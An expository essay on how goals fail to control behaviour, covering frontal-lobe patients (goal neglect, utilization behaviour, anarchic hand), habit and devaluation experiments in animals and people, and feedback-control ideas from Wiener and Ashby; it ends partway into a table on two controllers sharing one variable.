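Ordinary life is less structured than the letter task, in which each trial lasts a few seconds and an experimenter decides when it starts. In 1991 the psychologists Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described patients who scored well on standard tests but could not organise several errands or subtasks. *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* (Cullen, Brennan and colleagues, 2016) describes the two tests that came out of this work. The six elements test takes place at a table, and the multiple errands test takes place in a real setting such as a shopping precinct. In both, the person has to divide a limited time between several activities, none of which needs to be difficult, while keeping to some overall rules.

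Patients who fail these tests typically know the overall goal but leave out some activities or spend far too long on one. A standard test gives them little chance to make those mistakes, because the examiner supplies each question and says when to move on. Hospitals can hide the problem in the same way. Williams, Wood and colleagues note in *The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* (2020) that many such difficulties emerge only when patients leave a structured ward and have to organise their own lives.

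Cullen and colleagues built a computer version of the task to isolate what these patients lack. Players have five minutes to play each of four simple games twice. Twelve healthy adults did this in a brain scanner, sometimes choosing when to change games and sometimes waiting for a researcher to tell them, about every 37 seconds. Just before a change, an area near the front of the right prefrontal cortex was more active when the players had chosen the moment themselves. The games and button presses were the same in both conditions, so the extra activity probably came from keeping track of the larger goal. Everyone in the scanner played all eight games without difficulty, so the study doesn't show that damage to this area would make someone fail.

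Duncan, Baddeley and Burgess tested three people who had frontal damage and disorganised behaviour but scored high on a conventional IQ test.

| | Conventional IQ | Culture Fair IQ |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 126 | 87 |
| Patient B | 130 | 109 |
| Patient C | 128 | 99 |

Their Culture Fair scores were 30 points lower on average. Most of the conventional test's many subtests require little fluid intelligence, so a person can do well on it after losing much of the ability to handle new problems. If these three are typical, the earlier claim that such patients had normal intelligence depended on which test was used.

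Cullen and colleagues' results point the other way. Among 18 patients with brain injuries, those who got through more of the computer games also did better on the six elements test and a similar test set in an imaginary hotel. But the number of games they got through had almost no correlation (0.025) with their performance on a test of visual reasoning. That would suggest that organising subtasks and solving puzzles can fail separately, but with so few patients, the study could easily have missed a real correlation of 0.4, which is about the strength of the link that Duncan and Baddeley found in their 90 healthy adults.

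### Using whatever is within reach

In 1983 the French neurologist François Lhermitte described patients who used objects he put in front of them, although he had not asked them to. He called this utilization behaviour. Lhermitte would show a patient an everyday object, such as a glass, and then bring it within reach of one hand. A healthy person might ask what he wanted, but his patients took the object and used it. *Utilization Behavior* (Iaccarino, Chieffi and Iavarone, 2014) reviews this and later work.

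Utilization behaviour can involve considerable skill. A patient who sees a picture and a hammer may take measurements and hang the picture on the wall, doing every step in the right order. This skill distinguishes it from action disorganization syndrome, in which patients bungle familiar tasks, for example by spooning butter into the coffee pot.

Whole settings can have the same effect as single objects. One patient, a former teacher, entered a lecture room that had a board and pens and began to treat his doctors as pupils. When Lhermitte told two patients that his home was a museum, they studied the furniture and commented on each picture. He called this broader pattern environmental dependency syndrome.

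When patients explain themselves, they say that they meant to do what they did. But their actions seem to depend on what is in front of them, and change when the surroundings change. The goal of the visit, talking to a doctor, has probably stopped guiding their behaviour, and they respond to the nearest object instead. It is less likely that they have acquired a new goal, such as hanging pictures, because someone who really wanted to hang pictures would go and look for a hammer.

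In milder cases it is harder to tell whether the patient has lost the goal at all. Niki, Kumada and colleagues (2019), in *Role of Frontal Functions in Executing Routine Sequential Tasks*, describe people with right frontal lobe damage who had to carry out everyday tasks with some unnecessary objects nearby. One patient had to wrap a gift at a table that also held a calligraphy set. He wrote out a list of gifts in calligraphy and then wrapped the present. No healthy participant did this, and the experimenters had said there was no need to use everything. But he still finished the task, and Niki and colleagues concede that someone who enjoys calligraphy might do the same at home. A tester who counted every use of an unnecessary object as a lapse would be assuming that the patient shared the tester's plan.

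### The anarchic hand

In anarchic hand, also known as alien hand syndrome, one of the patient's hands reaches for things and performs quite complex, purposeful acts that the patient insists they are not doing. A typical remark is "The arm is moving by itself." Sometimes the hand opposes what the other hand is doing, like two controllers acting on one variable.

| | What happens | What the patient says |
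|---|---|---|
| Goal neglect | The person ignores a rule | "I know the rule" |
| Utilization behaviour | The person uses an object without being asked | "I wanted to" |
| Anarchic hand | One hand acts against the person's wishes | "I'm not doing it" |

Iaccarino and colleagues summarise a theory by Frith and coworkers that could explain the difference between utilization behaviour and anarchic hand. According to the theory, the brain predicts the result of each movement and compares it with the result the person wants. A person with utilization behaviour has no clear goal to compare with, so picking up the glass does not seem wrong to them. By the same reasoning, a person with an anarchic hand still has a goal, notices that the hand is not serving it, and disowns the movement.

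What patients say is shaky evidence for this, because doctors use the patient's account to tell the two conditions apart. Iaccarino and colleagues advise ruling out utilization behaviour if the patient denies wanting to make the movement. It is therefore unsurprising that patients with utilization behaviour say they meant to act, since anyone who said otherwise would get a different diagnosis. They might also be making up a reason afterwards. Perez Velazquez (2012), in *The biophysical bases of will-less behaviors*, takes their actions to be unintentional and compares them to reflexes.

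Brain recordings might help settle this. Perez Velazquez cites a scan of a single patient with an alien hand. When the patient moved the hand deliberately, many parts of the brain became active. When the hand moved without the patient intending it, only the main motor area on the opposite side of the brain did. If a patient with utilization behaviour picked up a glass and showed the widespread pattern, that would be some reason to believe he meant to pick it up. Perez Velazquez knew of no study that had looked at coordinated brain activity in these patients.

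Another case suggests that utilization behaviour and anarchic hand are more alike than they seem. Boccardi and coworkers described a patient, CU, who showed utilization behaviour after a stroke on both sides of the supplementary motor area, a region that helps to start and restrain movements. They proposed that CU had in effect two anarchic hands. This makes anatomical sense, but it does not explain why, if the mechanism is the same, someone with one anarchic hand disowns it while someone with two says that everything is as intended. Perhaps a person needs one hand that follows their intentions to notice that the other does not.

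### Competing routines and a supervisor

The best-known attempt to explain these failures together is a model by the psychologists Donald Norman and Tim Shallice. In their model, learned routines such as pouring tea or cutting string are called schemas. The sight of a teapot activates the tea-pouring schema even if the person doesn't want tea. Active schemas suppress one another until the strongest takes control, a process that Norman and Shallice call contention scheduling. This is usually enough in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, or when the strongest habit is the wrong one, a supervisory attentional system strengthens some schemas and weakens others so that the right one takes control. The system does not carry out the action itself.

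The man with the scissors can illustrate this. Suppose that the sight of scissors and string gives cutting a strength of 6, and that the instruction gives waiting a strength of 3. These figures are invented:

| | Waiting | Cutting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal supervision adds 5 | 8 | 6 | He waits |
| Weak supervision adds 2 | 5 | 6 | He cuts |
| Weak supervision, and a reminder adds 2 | 7 | 6 | He waits |
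| Weak supervision, scissors out of sight | 5 | 1 | He waits |

In the second row he still knows the instruction, and it still pulls him towards waiting, but not hard enough. In the third row he is like the people in the letter task who began to follow the sign after a reminder. The real patient kept cutting despite his reminder, so the gap must have been wider for him.

The model predicts several kinds of failure when supervision weakens. The most obvious is that objects will trigger their usual routines, as in utilization behaviour. Another is that a person will carry on with whatever they are already doing because nothing strengthens the alternative, as happened to the 14 people in the letter task who stayed on the side where they had started. If nothing nearby triggers a routine, the person may do nothing, so the same weakness could look like utilization behaviour or loss of initiative,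 depending on which objects are around.

An old routine may also return if something triggers it. In *Rule reactivation and capture errors in goal directed behaviour*, Roca, García and colleagues (2018) describe four people who spent a minute listing words beginning with P and then had a minute to name animals beginning with any letter. One of them, a 70-year-old man with frontotemporal dementia, correctly named four animals and then one that began with P. For the rest of the minute, he listed P-words that were not animals. Another, a healthy lawyer of the same age, did much the same after half a minute.

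Roca and colleagues picked these four from the records of 52 people, and they don't say how many others named an animal beginning with P without slipping. To test the idea, they had 101 healthy people repeat lists of digits and letters under a series of changing rules. Occasionally, a list had the same answer under the old rule and the new one, as 2-8-8-2 does when repeated forwards or backwards. People made more errors on the next list, as the model would predict. But they did not necessarily go back to the old rule, so the interference seems to be more general than one routine taking over from another.

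Practice partly protects a task when supervision is weak, as expected if contention scheduling can manage well-practised tasks alone. Duncan and colleagues found in 1996 that novelty is one of the conditions that encourage neglect, and people who had once followed the sign in the letter task rarely stopped doing so. But Niki and colleagues describe a patient who went wrong when wrapping a gift, a task familiar to most adults. They conclude that people need some frontal control even in routine tasks, to fit the routine to the occasion.

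Other findings fit the model less well. If the model is right and patients' supervision has failed, they should do badly on other tests that depend on it. Besnard and coworkers, whose work Iaccarino and colleagues describe, compared frontal patients who used objects or imitated the examiner with frontal patients who did neither. The two groups did equally well on tests of planning and control, except that the first group took longer on one test. The researchers also point out that some patients copy an examiner's gestures, which is hard to explain as a habit triggered by an object.

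The model can also accommodate almost any result. It implies that patients who are absorbed in one task should be less likely to pick up stray objects, because another schema is already active. Yet in 1989 Shallice himself reported a patient who picked up stray objects while absorbed in a task. A defender can reply that the object must have been an unusually strong trigger, but nobody can show that this is wrong without measuring the trigger's strength separately.

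The supervisor may also have more than one part. Balani and coworkers found signs of two separate faults in FK, a patient with utilization behaviour after carbon monoxide poisoning. He did not give the goals of the task priority over other things he had in mind, and he had trouble holding back the response once something irrelevant had come to mind.

### The site of the damage and the examiner's part

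Lhermitte thought that the parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, draw a person towards objects and that the frontal lobes normally restrain them, so frontal damage would release the tendency to grab and use things. But Iaccarino and colleagues list cases with damage in many places, including the underside and inner surface of the frontal lobes, the caudate nucleus in the basal ganglia, and the thalamus. The damage may be on the left, the right or both sides. Lhermitte even reported utilization or imitation behaviour in 18 psychiatric patients with major depression.

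Some researchers now look for the imbalance within the frontal lobes. Goldberg proposed that regions on the inner surface drive actions that come from a person's own intentions, while regions on the outer surface drive responses to the surroundings. Damage to the inner regions would weaken the first kind of action and let the second dominate. This theory fits CU's stroke well and helps explain why the same area is involved in some cases of lost initiative.

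Damage elsewhere could have the same effect by disconnecting these regions. Ishihara and coworkers found utilization behaviour in a man with damage to the white matter under the left frontal lobe, which carries connections between regions, and suggested that disconnection was the cause. At the time of the review, no one had tested this idea in these patients using scans that trace such connections. Until someone does, disconnection is a convenient explanation for the scattered lesions, since it could explain almost any lesion.

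The other dispute is about whether the examiner prompts the behavior. If a doctor silently holds out a glass, a patient may reasonably take it as a request. In 1989, Shallice and coworkers tried to avoid this by leaving objects on the desk while the patient worked on something else. They called object use in this situation "incidental", as opposed to the "induced" kind that Lhermitte observed. Besnard and coworkers added a third method, in which the patient describes an everyday activity and the examiner suddenly uncovers some objects.

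Besnard and coworkers tried all three methods on 60 patients with brain damage and saw no incidental use. Of the 30 with frontal damage, 3 used objects when the examiner offered them and 12 when the examiner uncovered them during a description. The researchers think the patients misread the social situation and assumed the examiner wanted them to use the objects. The figures fit that view, since patients used objects only when the examiner had drawn attention to them. The figures also fit Norman and Shallice's model, in which describing how to pour a drink should activate the pouring schema and seeing a bottle should then activate it further.

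Patients with frontotemporal dementia are harder to explain with the social account. Ghosh and coworkers found incidental use, when nobody was offering the patients anything, in 66% of those with the behavioural variant and in none of those with Alzheimer's disease. But Bathgate and coworkers had earlier found no utilization behaviour in either disease, possibly because their patients were at a different stage of illness.

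The man with the scissors and string also can't have thought he was being invited to cut, because the examiner had told him not to, and he repeated the instruction correctly as he went on cutting.

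## Rats that keep working for a reward they no longer want

The man with the scissors could state the instruction he was ignoring, but rats can't talk, so researchers need another way to tell whether a rat presses a lever to get food or just because the lever is in front of it. Since the 1980s, many have used outcome devaluation, a test in which they make a reward unwanted and check whether the action that earned it declines.

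*Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* describes a typical experiment. In separate sessions, a rat learns to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. The experimenters then let it eat pellets until it wants no more. Finally, they give it both levers together for the first time, with neither delivering anything. A typical rat presses the sugar lever more. Experimenters can also make a food unwanted by pairing it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. *Place vs. Response Learning* calls this perhaps the most common method.

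To pass the test, the rat has to know which lever produced pellets and act on the fact that it no longer wants them. Researchers call an action goal-directed if it declines after devaluation and a habit if it continues. These definitions rely on the result of an intervention, as do some AI researchers' definitions of an agent, so researchers don't have to guess at the rat's motives. The drawback is that continued pressing counts as a habit whatever its cause.

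The levers deliver no food in the final test, so the rat can rely only on what it learned before. Suppose a rat has learned that pressing is worthwhile but not what pressing produces. If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat would press, get a pellet it didn't want, and press a little less next time. It would soon look goal-directed.

Testing without food can change the result. In *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning*, Balleine and Dickinson (2000) damaged rats' insular cortex, a brain region that handles taste. Devaluation then had less effect on these rats' behaviour than on that of healthy rats, but only when the levers delivered no food during the test.

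### How practice turns an action into a habit

Rats tend to become less sensitive to devaluation as they practise. In 2003, researchers in Cardiff tested how this change depends on two parts of the medial prefrontal cortex, the prelimbic cortex and the infralimbic cortex just below it. They destroyed the prelimbic cortex in 11 rats and the infralimbic cortex in another 11, and gave 10 rats sham surgery. After examining the brains, they excluded one rat from the prelimbic group and four from the infralimbic group because their lesions had missed part of the target or spread beyond it.

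Each rat learned to press a lever in one box for pellets and a lever in another box for sugar solution. It earned about 500 rewards from one lever over 20 sessions, and only 50 from the other. It then spent an hour eating one of the two rewards, followed by 15 minutes with each lever and no food. Two days later, it repeated the test after eating the other reward. This let the researchers compare how much a rat pressed a lever after filling up on that lever's reward and after filling up on the other one, a difference that a full stomach alone would not produce.

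| | Lever with 50 rewards | Lever with 500 rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery (10 rats) | Pressed less | No clear change |
| Prelimbic damage (10 rats) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Infralimbic damage (7 rats) | Pressed less | Pressed less |

Rats with sham surgery were goal-directed on the lever they had used little and habitual on the one they had used a lot. Rats with prelimbic damage were habitual on both, and rats with infralimbic damage were goal-directed on both. These opposite effects on the same measure are hard to explain as different amounts of damage to one mechanism.

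The groups learned at the same rate during training, and by the end they pressed the familiar lever about 15 times a minute and the other about 8. Someone watching the rats work for food could not have told which of them were still working for a goal.

Balleine and Dickinson had reported in 1998 that damage to the medial prefrontal cortex made rats insensitive to devaluation, and the Cardiff experiment confirmed this with more precise lesions. The Cardiff researchers operated before training, and *Where Actions Meet Outcomes*, a review of this work, reports that prelimbic damage after training does not have the same effect. The prelimbic cortex therefore seems to help a rat learn what its actions produce, and a rat that has already learned this seems able to pursue a goal without it.

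The infralimbic damage stopped a habit from taking over, but it was done before the habit had formed, so the experiment did not test whether damage can undo an existing habit. The Cardiff researchers doubt that the infralimbic cortex stores habits. They suggest that it holds back goal-directed actions so that older responses can take control, and that habits depend on the striatum.

### Habits and the striatum

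In *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) studied the upper outer part of the striatum. They trained rats to press a lever for sugar on an interval schedule, which makes a new reward available only after some time has passed. On such a schedule, pressing faster earns little extra, and rats readily form habits.

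After training rats to press a lever for sugar, Yin and colleagues used lithium chloride to put some of them off it. This reduced how much sugar they ate by similar amounts in rats with striatal damage and rats with sham surgery. When the lever returned without any sugar, the rats with sham surgery kept pressing, while those with striatal damage pressed less. In a second experiment, rats that instead had damage to the upper inner part of the striatum also kept pressing. Yin and colleagues conclude that when the habit system fails, the goal-directed system takes over again.

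The second experiment shows that damage to the striatum does not always prevent habits, but it reveals little about what the inner part does. The uninjured rats were already acting out of habit, so damage that destroyed goal-directed control would have made no visible difference.

Inflammation in the inner part of the striatum can make rats more goal-directed than healthy ones, at least as this test measures it. *Dorsomedial striatal neuroinflammation causes excessive goal-directed action control by disrupting astrocyte function* reports that rats with this inflammation did not develop habits on a schedule that normally produces them. They also worked for longer than healthy rats when each reward required more presses than the last, so their motivation may have increased too.

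### Updating a value and using it

An animal might keep choosing an unwanted food because its brain has not registered the drop in value, or has registered it but does not use it when choosing. In *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015) separated these two failures in monkeys by silencing small areas of the orbitofrontal cortex at different times.

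Five monkeys learned 60 pairs of pictures on a touchscreen. One picture in each pair earned food. Half of these pictures earned one kind, such as a peanut, and half earned another, such as an M&M. In the test, the monkeys chose 30 times between a peanut picture and an M&M picture. A monkey full of peanuts should mostly choose the M&M pictures.

The researchers scored how far each monkey shifted, as a share of the largest shift possible. Suppose that a monkey normally picks 16 peanut pictures and 14 M&M pictures. After a meal of peanuts it picks only 4 peanut pictures, and after a meal of M&Ms in another week it picks only 6 M&M pictures. It has moved 12 choices away from peanuts and 8 away from M&Ms, out of a possible 30, so it scores 20/30, or 0.67. (These figures are invented.)

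Before or after the meal, the researchers injected a drug that temporarily silences neurons. They put it either in area 13, towards the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, or in area 11, about five millimetres further forward.

| | Drug before the meal | Drug after the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Area 13 | Shifted less | Normal |
| Area 11 | Normal | Shifted less |

A drug given before the meal would still be working when the monkeys made their choices. But silencing area 13 only during the choices did not impair them, so the monkeys must have needed it during the meal, while the food was losing its value. Monkeys given the drug in area 11 after the meal had already had the chance to update the food's value, but they made less use of the updated value when choosing.

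Control tests support this reading. Without a meal beforehand, the drug did not change the monkeys' choices, whichever area it silenced. Silencing area 11 did not make them worse at the 60 pairs they already knew. Even with the drug, three monkeys offered the foods themselves instead of pictures reliably took the one they had not just eaten. They still wanted the right food, but with area 11 silenced they were worse at choosing the picture that would get it. Murray and colleagues compare this to goal neglect in people with frontal damage.

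The monkeys also chose normally when the researchers silenced area 11 before the meal, which fits less well because the area should still have been silent during the choices. Murray and colleagues suggest that neighbouring areas take over if area 11 was silent while the food's value was being updated. That is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and it would mean that area 11 is only one of several routes by which value affects choice.

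The effect of damage also depends on where in the prefrontal cortex it occurs. *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task* reports that monkeys with damage just to the side of the orbitofrontal cortex did badly on a task that required a strategy but, unlike monkeys with orbitofrontal damage, responded normally to devaluation.

These findings may not apply to lever presses. *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex* (Panayi and Killcross, 2018) reports that damage to the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats disrupted the effect of devaluation when a signal predicted food, but not when the rats had to act to earn it. The monkeys' pictures could have worked like such signals. If so, the monkeys may have had trouble recalling what a picture predicted, but no trouble linking an action to its result.

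### People who keep collecting food they don't want

Reber, Feinstein and colleagues (2017), in *Selective impairment of goal-directed decision-making*, adapted the test for six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Manohar and Akam (2017) describe the procedure in *Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires*. Participants learned to press one key for a sweet food and another for a savoury one. Two vending machines delivered the food in capsules. After collecting as much of each food as they wanted, participants ate as much as they could of one of them from a bowl. They then used the keys again, knowing they would have to eat whatever they collected.

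After filling up on a food, healthy people and patients with temporal lobe damage pressed less often for it. The six other patients pressed as often as before. They too rated the food as less desirable, though, so they seem to have known that they no longer wanted it.

Manohar and Akam point out that the machines kept delivering capsules during the final test. Healthy participants could therefore have learned from each unwanted capsule to press less, and the patients might just have learned more slowly. Earlier studies had found that people with this kind of damage adapt poorly when the rewarded choice changes. Manohar and Akam suggest telling participants they will receive the food later, so that the machines can stay empty during the test. They also suggest a comparison in which one key stops working. If the patients adapted normally to that, general inflexibility would be a less likely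 explanation.

Other evidence suggests that these patients do not persist with everything. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* describes 23 people with brain lesions who could stick with a goal they had chosen or switch to another. People usually stick with a goal for longer than they should, but those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tended to do this less. The vending machine study tested different patients on a different task, so this evidence is only indirect.

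### Other reasons to keep pressing

To check whether rats that kept pressing still wanted the food, the Cardiff researchers offered their rats both foods after each test. All three groups ate at least four times as much of the other food as of the one they had filled up on. During the test, devaluation also reduced visits to the food tray in every group, including rats that kept pressing the lever as before. Animals may also eat different amounts before a test, and one that eats less of a food will be less tired of it. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports no difference between conditions or groups in how much the mice ate before each test.

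The Cardiff rats could tell the two foods and the two levers apart, so confusion between them probably doesn't explain the rats' behavior. Their eating showed that they could distinguish the foods. The researchers used very different boxes to keep the levers distinct, and in the first full session with the new lever, the rats pressed it about twice a minute, compared with 10 to 12 times for the familiar one.

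A memory failure is harder to rule out. The rats with insular damage may have known which lever produced which food but forgotten, until they tasted it, that they no longer wanted one of the foods. In the test, this forgetting would look like habit even though it isn't. Delivering food in a second test doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because both a forgetful rat and a habitual one could learn from the food.

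In a different test, called contingency degradation, experimenters leave the food's value alone but start giving the food out whether or not the rat presses. A rat that presses in order to get food should press less, since pressing no longer makes a difference. A rat that had only forgotten it was tired of pellets should pass this test. According to *Where Actions Meet Outcomes*, rats with prelimbic damage from before training fail both tests, so forgetting a food's new value can't fully explain their behaviour.

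Even with all these checks, researchers diagnose a habit when devaluation makes no detectable difference, and experiments with small groups often miss real differences. Results also vary. In 1985, Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several levers for several rewards and found that the amount of practice did not affect their sensitivity to devaluation. One suggestion is that switching between rewards keeps rats aware of what each lever does.

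### The difficulty of producing habits in people

Practice has turned rats' actions into habits in many experiments, but this has been much harder to achieve in healthy people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failures to produce habits experimentally. Four laboratories later ran a joint preregistered experiment and found no statistical evidence that more training made people's actions more habitual.

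The reason is unclear. People know they are in an experiment and may realize that pressing for something worthless is pointless. Laboratory training is also short compared with the years of practice behind many everyday habits.

Healthy people sometimes respond for an outcome that has lost its value. *Conflicted between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control, an fMRI Investigation* treats these "slips of action" as moments when a learned response to a picture overrides knowledge of the outcome. But *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a related test used in de Wit's earlier work and found that people knew enough about the outcomes that this knowledge could have guided responses that looked habitual.

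The same doubt applies to the patients at the vending machines. Reber and colleagues take the patients' normal learning of the keys as evidence that habitual control had survived. But if even long training rarely makes healthy people act out of habit in the laboratory, the patients may not have formed a habit during the experiment either. They could have known what each key produced, and that they no longer wanted it, and still not have changed which keys they pressed.

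## Feedback loops that oscillate, adapt or fight each other

A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting without regard to the result, whereas in a feedback system the result of each action shapes the next. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) based its account of purpose on this kind of feedback. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the paper to a wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project did not succeed, but it led Wiener, a mathematician, to think of purpose as action that reduces the difference between the current state and a goal.

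Rosenblueth and colleagues call behaviour purposeful if it heads for some final condition. That excludes a clock, which runs in an orderly way but heads for no such condition, and includes a homing torpedo, because signals from the target correct its course. This correction is negative feedback, in which a system uses its distance from the goal to reduce that distance. The paper says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, but it also lists a kind that has none, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for the snake to correct its aim on the way. Perhaps the snake uses feedback between strikes, but the definition still covers a single strike made without it.

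The paper's account of how a loop goes wrong has lasted better. Suppose a machine chasing a moving light turns too far. The light is now off to the other side, so the machine turns back harder and overshoots by more. Its swings grow until it misses the light altogether. Something similar happens to people with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. At rest they have no obvious problem, but when a patient tries to bring a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. Doctors call this a purpose tremor or intention tremor.

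The patient understands the request, and his hand is steady until he tries to carry it out. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggest that the cerebellum mainly controls feedback during purposeful movement. Their only evidence is that the patient resembles the machine, and they measured neither.

### Gain and delay

Rosenblueth and colleagues attribute the swings to poor damping. A simple model shows how they can also arise from a loop's gain and delay. Gain is the size of the correction for each unit of error, and delay is the time between an error and the correction based on it. Some delay is unavoidable because signals take time to travel. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, another early text on feedback, notes that every such system is a closed path with its own natural period.

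Suppose that someone in a shower is adjusting the tap, and let *x*(*t*) be the number of degrees by which the water is too hot at step *t*. If she corrects *k* times the current error, then

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t*) = (1 − *k*) *x*(*t*)

Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*. The error shrinks toward zero if 1 − *k* is between −1 and 1, that is, if *k* is between 0 and 2. When *k* is between 1 and 2, she overshoots, but by less each time.

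Now suppose that she responds to the temperature one step ago:

*x*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t*−1)

This loop settles only if *k* is between 0 and 1. If every step multiplies the error by the same number *z*, then *z*² − *z* + *k* = 0, and the two roots of this equation multiply to *k*. When *k* is above ¼, the roots are a pair of complex numbers of size √*k*, so the error swings back and forth, and the swings shrink if *k* is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. When *k* is between 0 and ¼, both roots are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the error fades without repeated swings.

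In the table below, the water is right until step 0, when it suddenly becomes 8 degrees too hot.

| Step | No delay, *k* = 1.5 | Delay, *k* = 1.5 | Delay, *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | −4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | −4 | 4 |
| 3 | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | −10 | −2 |
| 5 | −0.25 | 14 | −2 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 29 | −1 |
| 7 | −0.06 | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.03 | −35.5 | 0.5 |

She wants the same temperature in all three columns. With a delay and a gain of 1.5, the error grows without limit. A real tap can't turn past fully hot or fully cold, so the water would swing between the two. Turning the tap less each time would help, but giving her a different target temperature would not.

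The same swings can come from different faults. A loop with no delay and a gain of 1.5 becomes unstable if it acquires a delay, and a delayed loop with a gain of 0.75 becomes unstable if its gain doubles, so a tremor alone doesn't show whether the delay or the gain has changed.

She could also keep the delay and the high gain if she predicted the temperature. A moment ago the water was 8 degrees too hot, and since then she has turned it down by 12, so it must now be 4 degrees too cold. If she responds to that estimate, she gets the same results as someone with no delay, as long as nothing else disturbs the water. Rosenblueth and colleagues give the example of a cat that runs to where a mouse is going to be. Many neuroscientists now think the cerebellum makes such predictions about the body's own movements. If so, damage to it could leave a patient steering his hand by out-of-date information.

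### A machine that rewires itself

Prediction doesn't help if the correction goes in the wrong direction. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby imagines an automatic pilot connected to the wing flaps back to front. Its set point is still level flight, but when the plane rolls slightly to the right, the automatic pilot keeps rolling it further to the right until it crashes.

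Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, that could recover from this fault. Each of its four units has a pivoted magnet on top and produces an electric current in proportion to how far the magnet has turned from the centre. This current pushes the magnets of the other three units, and their movements in turn affect the first. Depending on how the connections are set, the magnets either return to the centre after a push or swing away faster and faster.

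Each unit has a switch with 25 positions, which changes the strength and direction of the incoming currents. Ashby took these strengths and directions from a table of random numbers. Whenever a magnet turns more than about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch moves to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back within the limit. The four switches have 390,625 (25⁴) combinations, and nothing in the machine indicates which ones are stable. The magnets' angles stand for what Ashby calls essential variables, such as body temperature, which an animal has to keep within limits to stay alive.

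In one test, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and pushed its magnet, which returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection. The magnet swung past the limit, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to bring the magnet back. When he reversed the connection again, the switch went through three settings before it reached one that worked. In another test, he reversed one unit's effect on another. The machine settled only after its switch reversed the second unit's effect on the first, so that the two reversals cancelled out.

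A homeostat with jammed switches would still return to the centre after a push, as long as its current settings were stable. Reversing a connection would expose the fault. In a lecture, Di Paolo (2006) distinguishes frequent small pushes from occasional lasting changes to the system itself. A thermostat can correct for a draught but not for crossed wires. The distinction is also relevant to language models that get back on topic after researchers disturb their internal activity.

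Ashby thought that animals adapt the way the homeostat does, and cited surgical experiments in support. In 1915 Marina reported that he had swapped the muscles that turn a monkey's eye inwards and outwards. Once the wound had healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together. Sperry later crossed the nerves that bend and straighten a spider monkey's arm. The monkey moved the arm very clumsily at first but came to use it almost normally.

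These recoveries show that the brain can compensate for a reversed connection, but not that it searches at random. Ashby notes two ways the homeostat differs from an animal. It has no partial success, since it fails until it finds a setting that works, whereas Sperry's monkey improved. It also usually loses its old settings, so if it adapts to one environment, then to another, and returns to the first, it has to start over.

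Ashby also describes a way to change the goal of such a machine without changing its limits. Suppose the machine keeps an internal reading between 0 and 10, and a sensor converts some outside quantity *a* into the reading 5*a* − 20. The reading stays in range only while *a* is between 4 and 6, so the machine holds *a* near 5. If someone alters the sensor so that it gives 5*a* + 5, the machine will hold *a* near 0 instead. An observer would think the machine had acquired a new goal, although only its sensor had changed. This can happen because, as *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* explains, a feedback loop acts to make what the system perceives match the set point. If the perception is wrong, the loop can achieve that match and still leave the outside quantity at the wrong value.

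### When the homeostat cannot recover

Sometimes the limits are in the wrong place, so the machine doesn't start searching until it is too late. Ashby compares this to a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. Several times her mother smelt burning flesh and found her leaning calmly against a hot stove. The homeostat also fails when danger is sudden, because trial and error needs some warning before the harm is done. The switches can also move too soon, before a good setting has had time to work, or so late that a bad one does serious damage.

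Even when a good setting exists, finding it may take too long. Suppose one setting in ten is stable in any given environment. If the machine needs a single setting that is stable in *N* unrelated environments, only one in 10^*N* will do. If the search takes a second on average for one environment, it takes 100 seconds for three and about 32 years for ten. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle put a simulated homeostat in a simulated robot and found that adding units made it slower.

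In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby sets out a more general limit, the law of requisite variety. Suppose a system faces *D* possible disturbances and has *R* possible responses, and for any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then turn at most one disturbance into the outcome the system needs, so *R* responses can deal with at most *R* disturbances. The same limit applies to every other outcome, so there must be at least *D*/*R* different outcomes. For example, a system with 3 responses to 12 disturbances will end up with at least 4 different outcomes, however it responds.

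A system can have enough responses and still fail, because they may be the wrong ones. A homeostat with one unit has 25 settings, and if none of them is stable after a particular fault, its switch will cycle through them forever. The law also suggests why an injury can go unnoticed. A person who has lost some possible responses may manage well on an ordinary day, when few things go wrong, but fail on an unusual one.

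### Two controllers and one variable

Control can also fail when every loop is working. Suppose two machines, each able to heat or cool, share a room that would be at 0 degrees if both were off. Machine A is set to 10 degrees and machine B to 20. The room's temperature is the sum of their outputs, measured in degrees of heating. At each step, each machine changes its output by half the gap between its set point and the room's temperature. Engineers call such a machine an integrating controller because it keeps adding to its output for as long as the gap lasts.

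| Step | Output of A | Output of B | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
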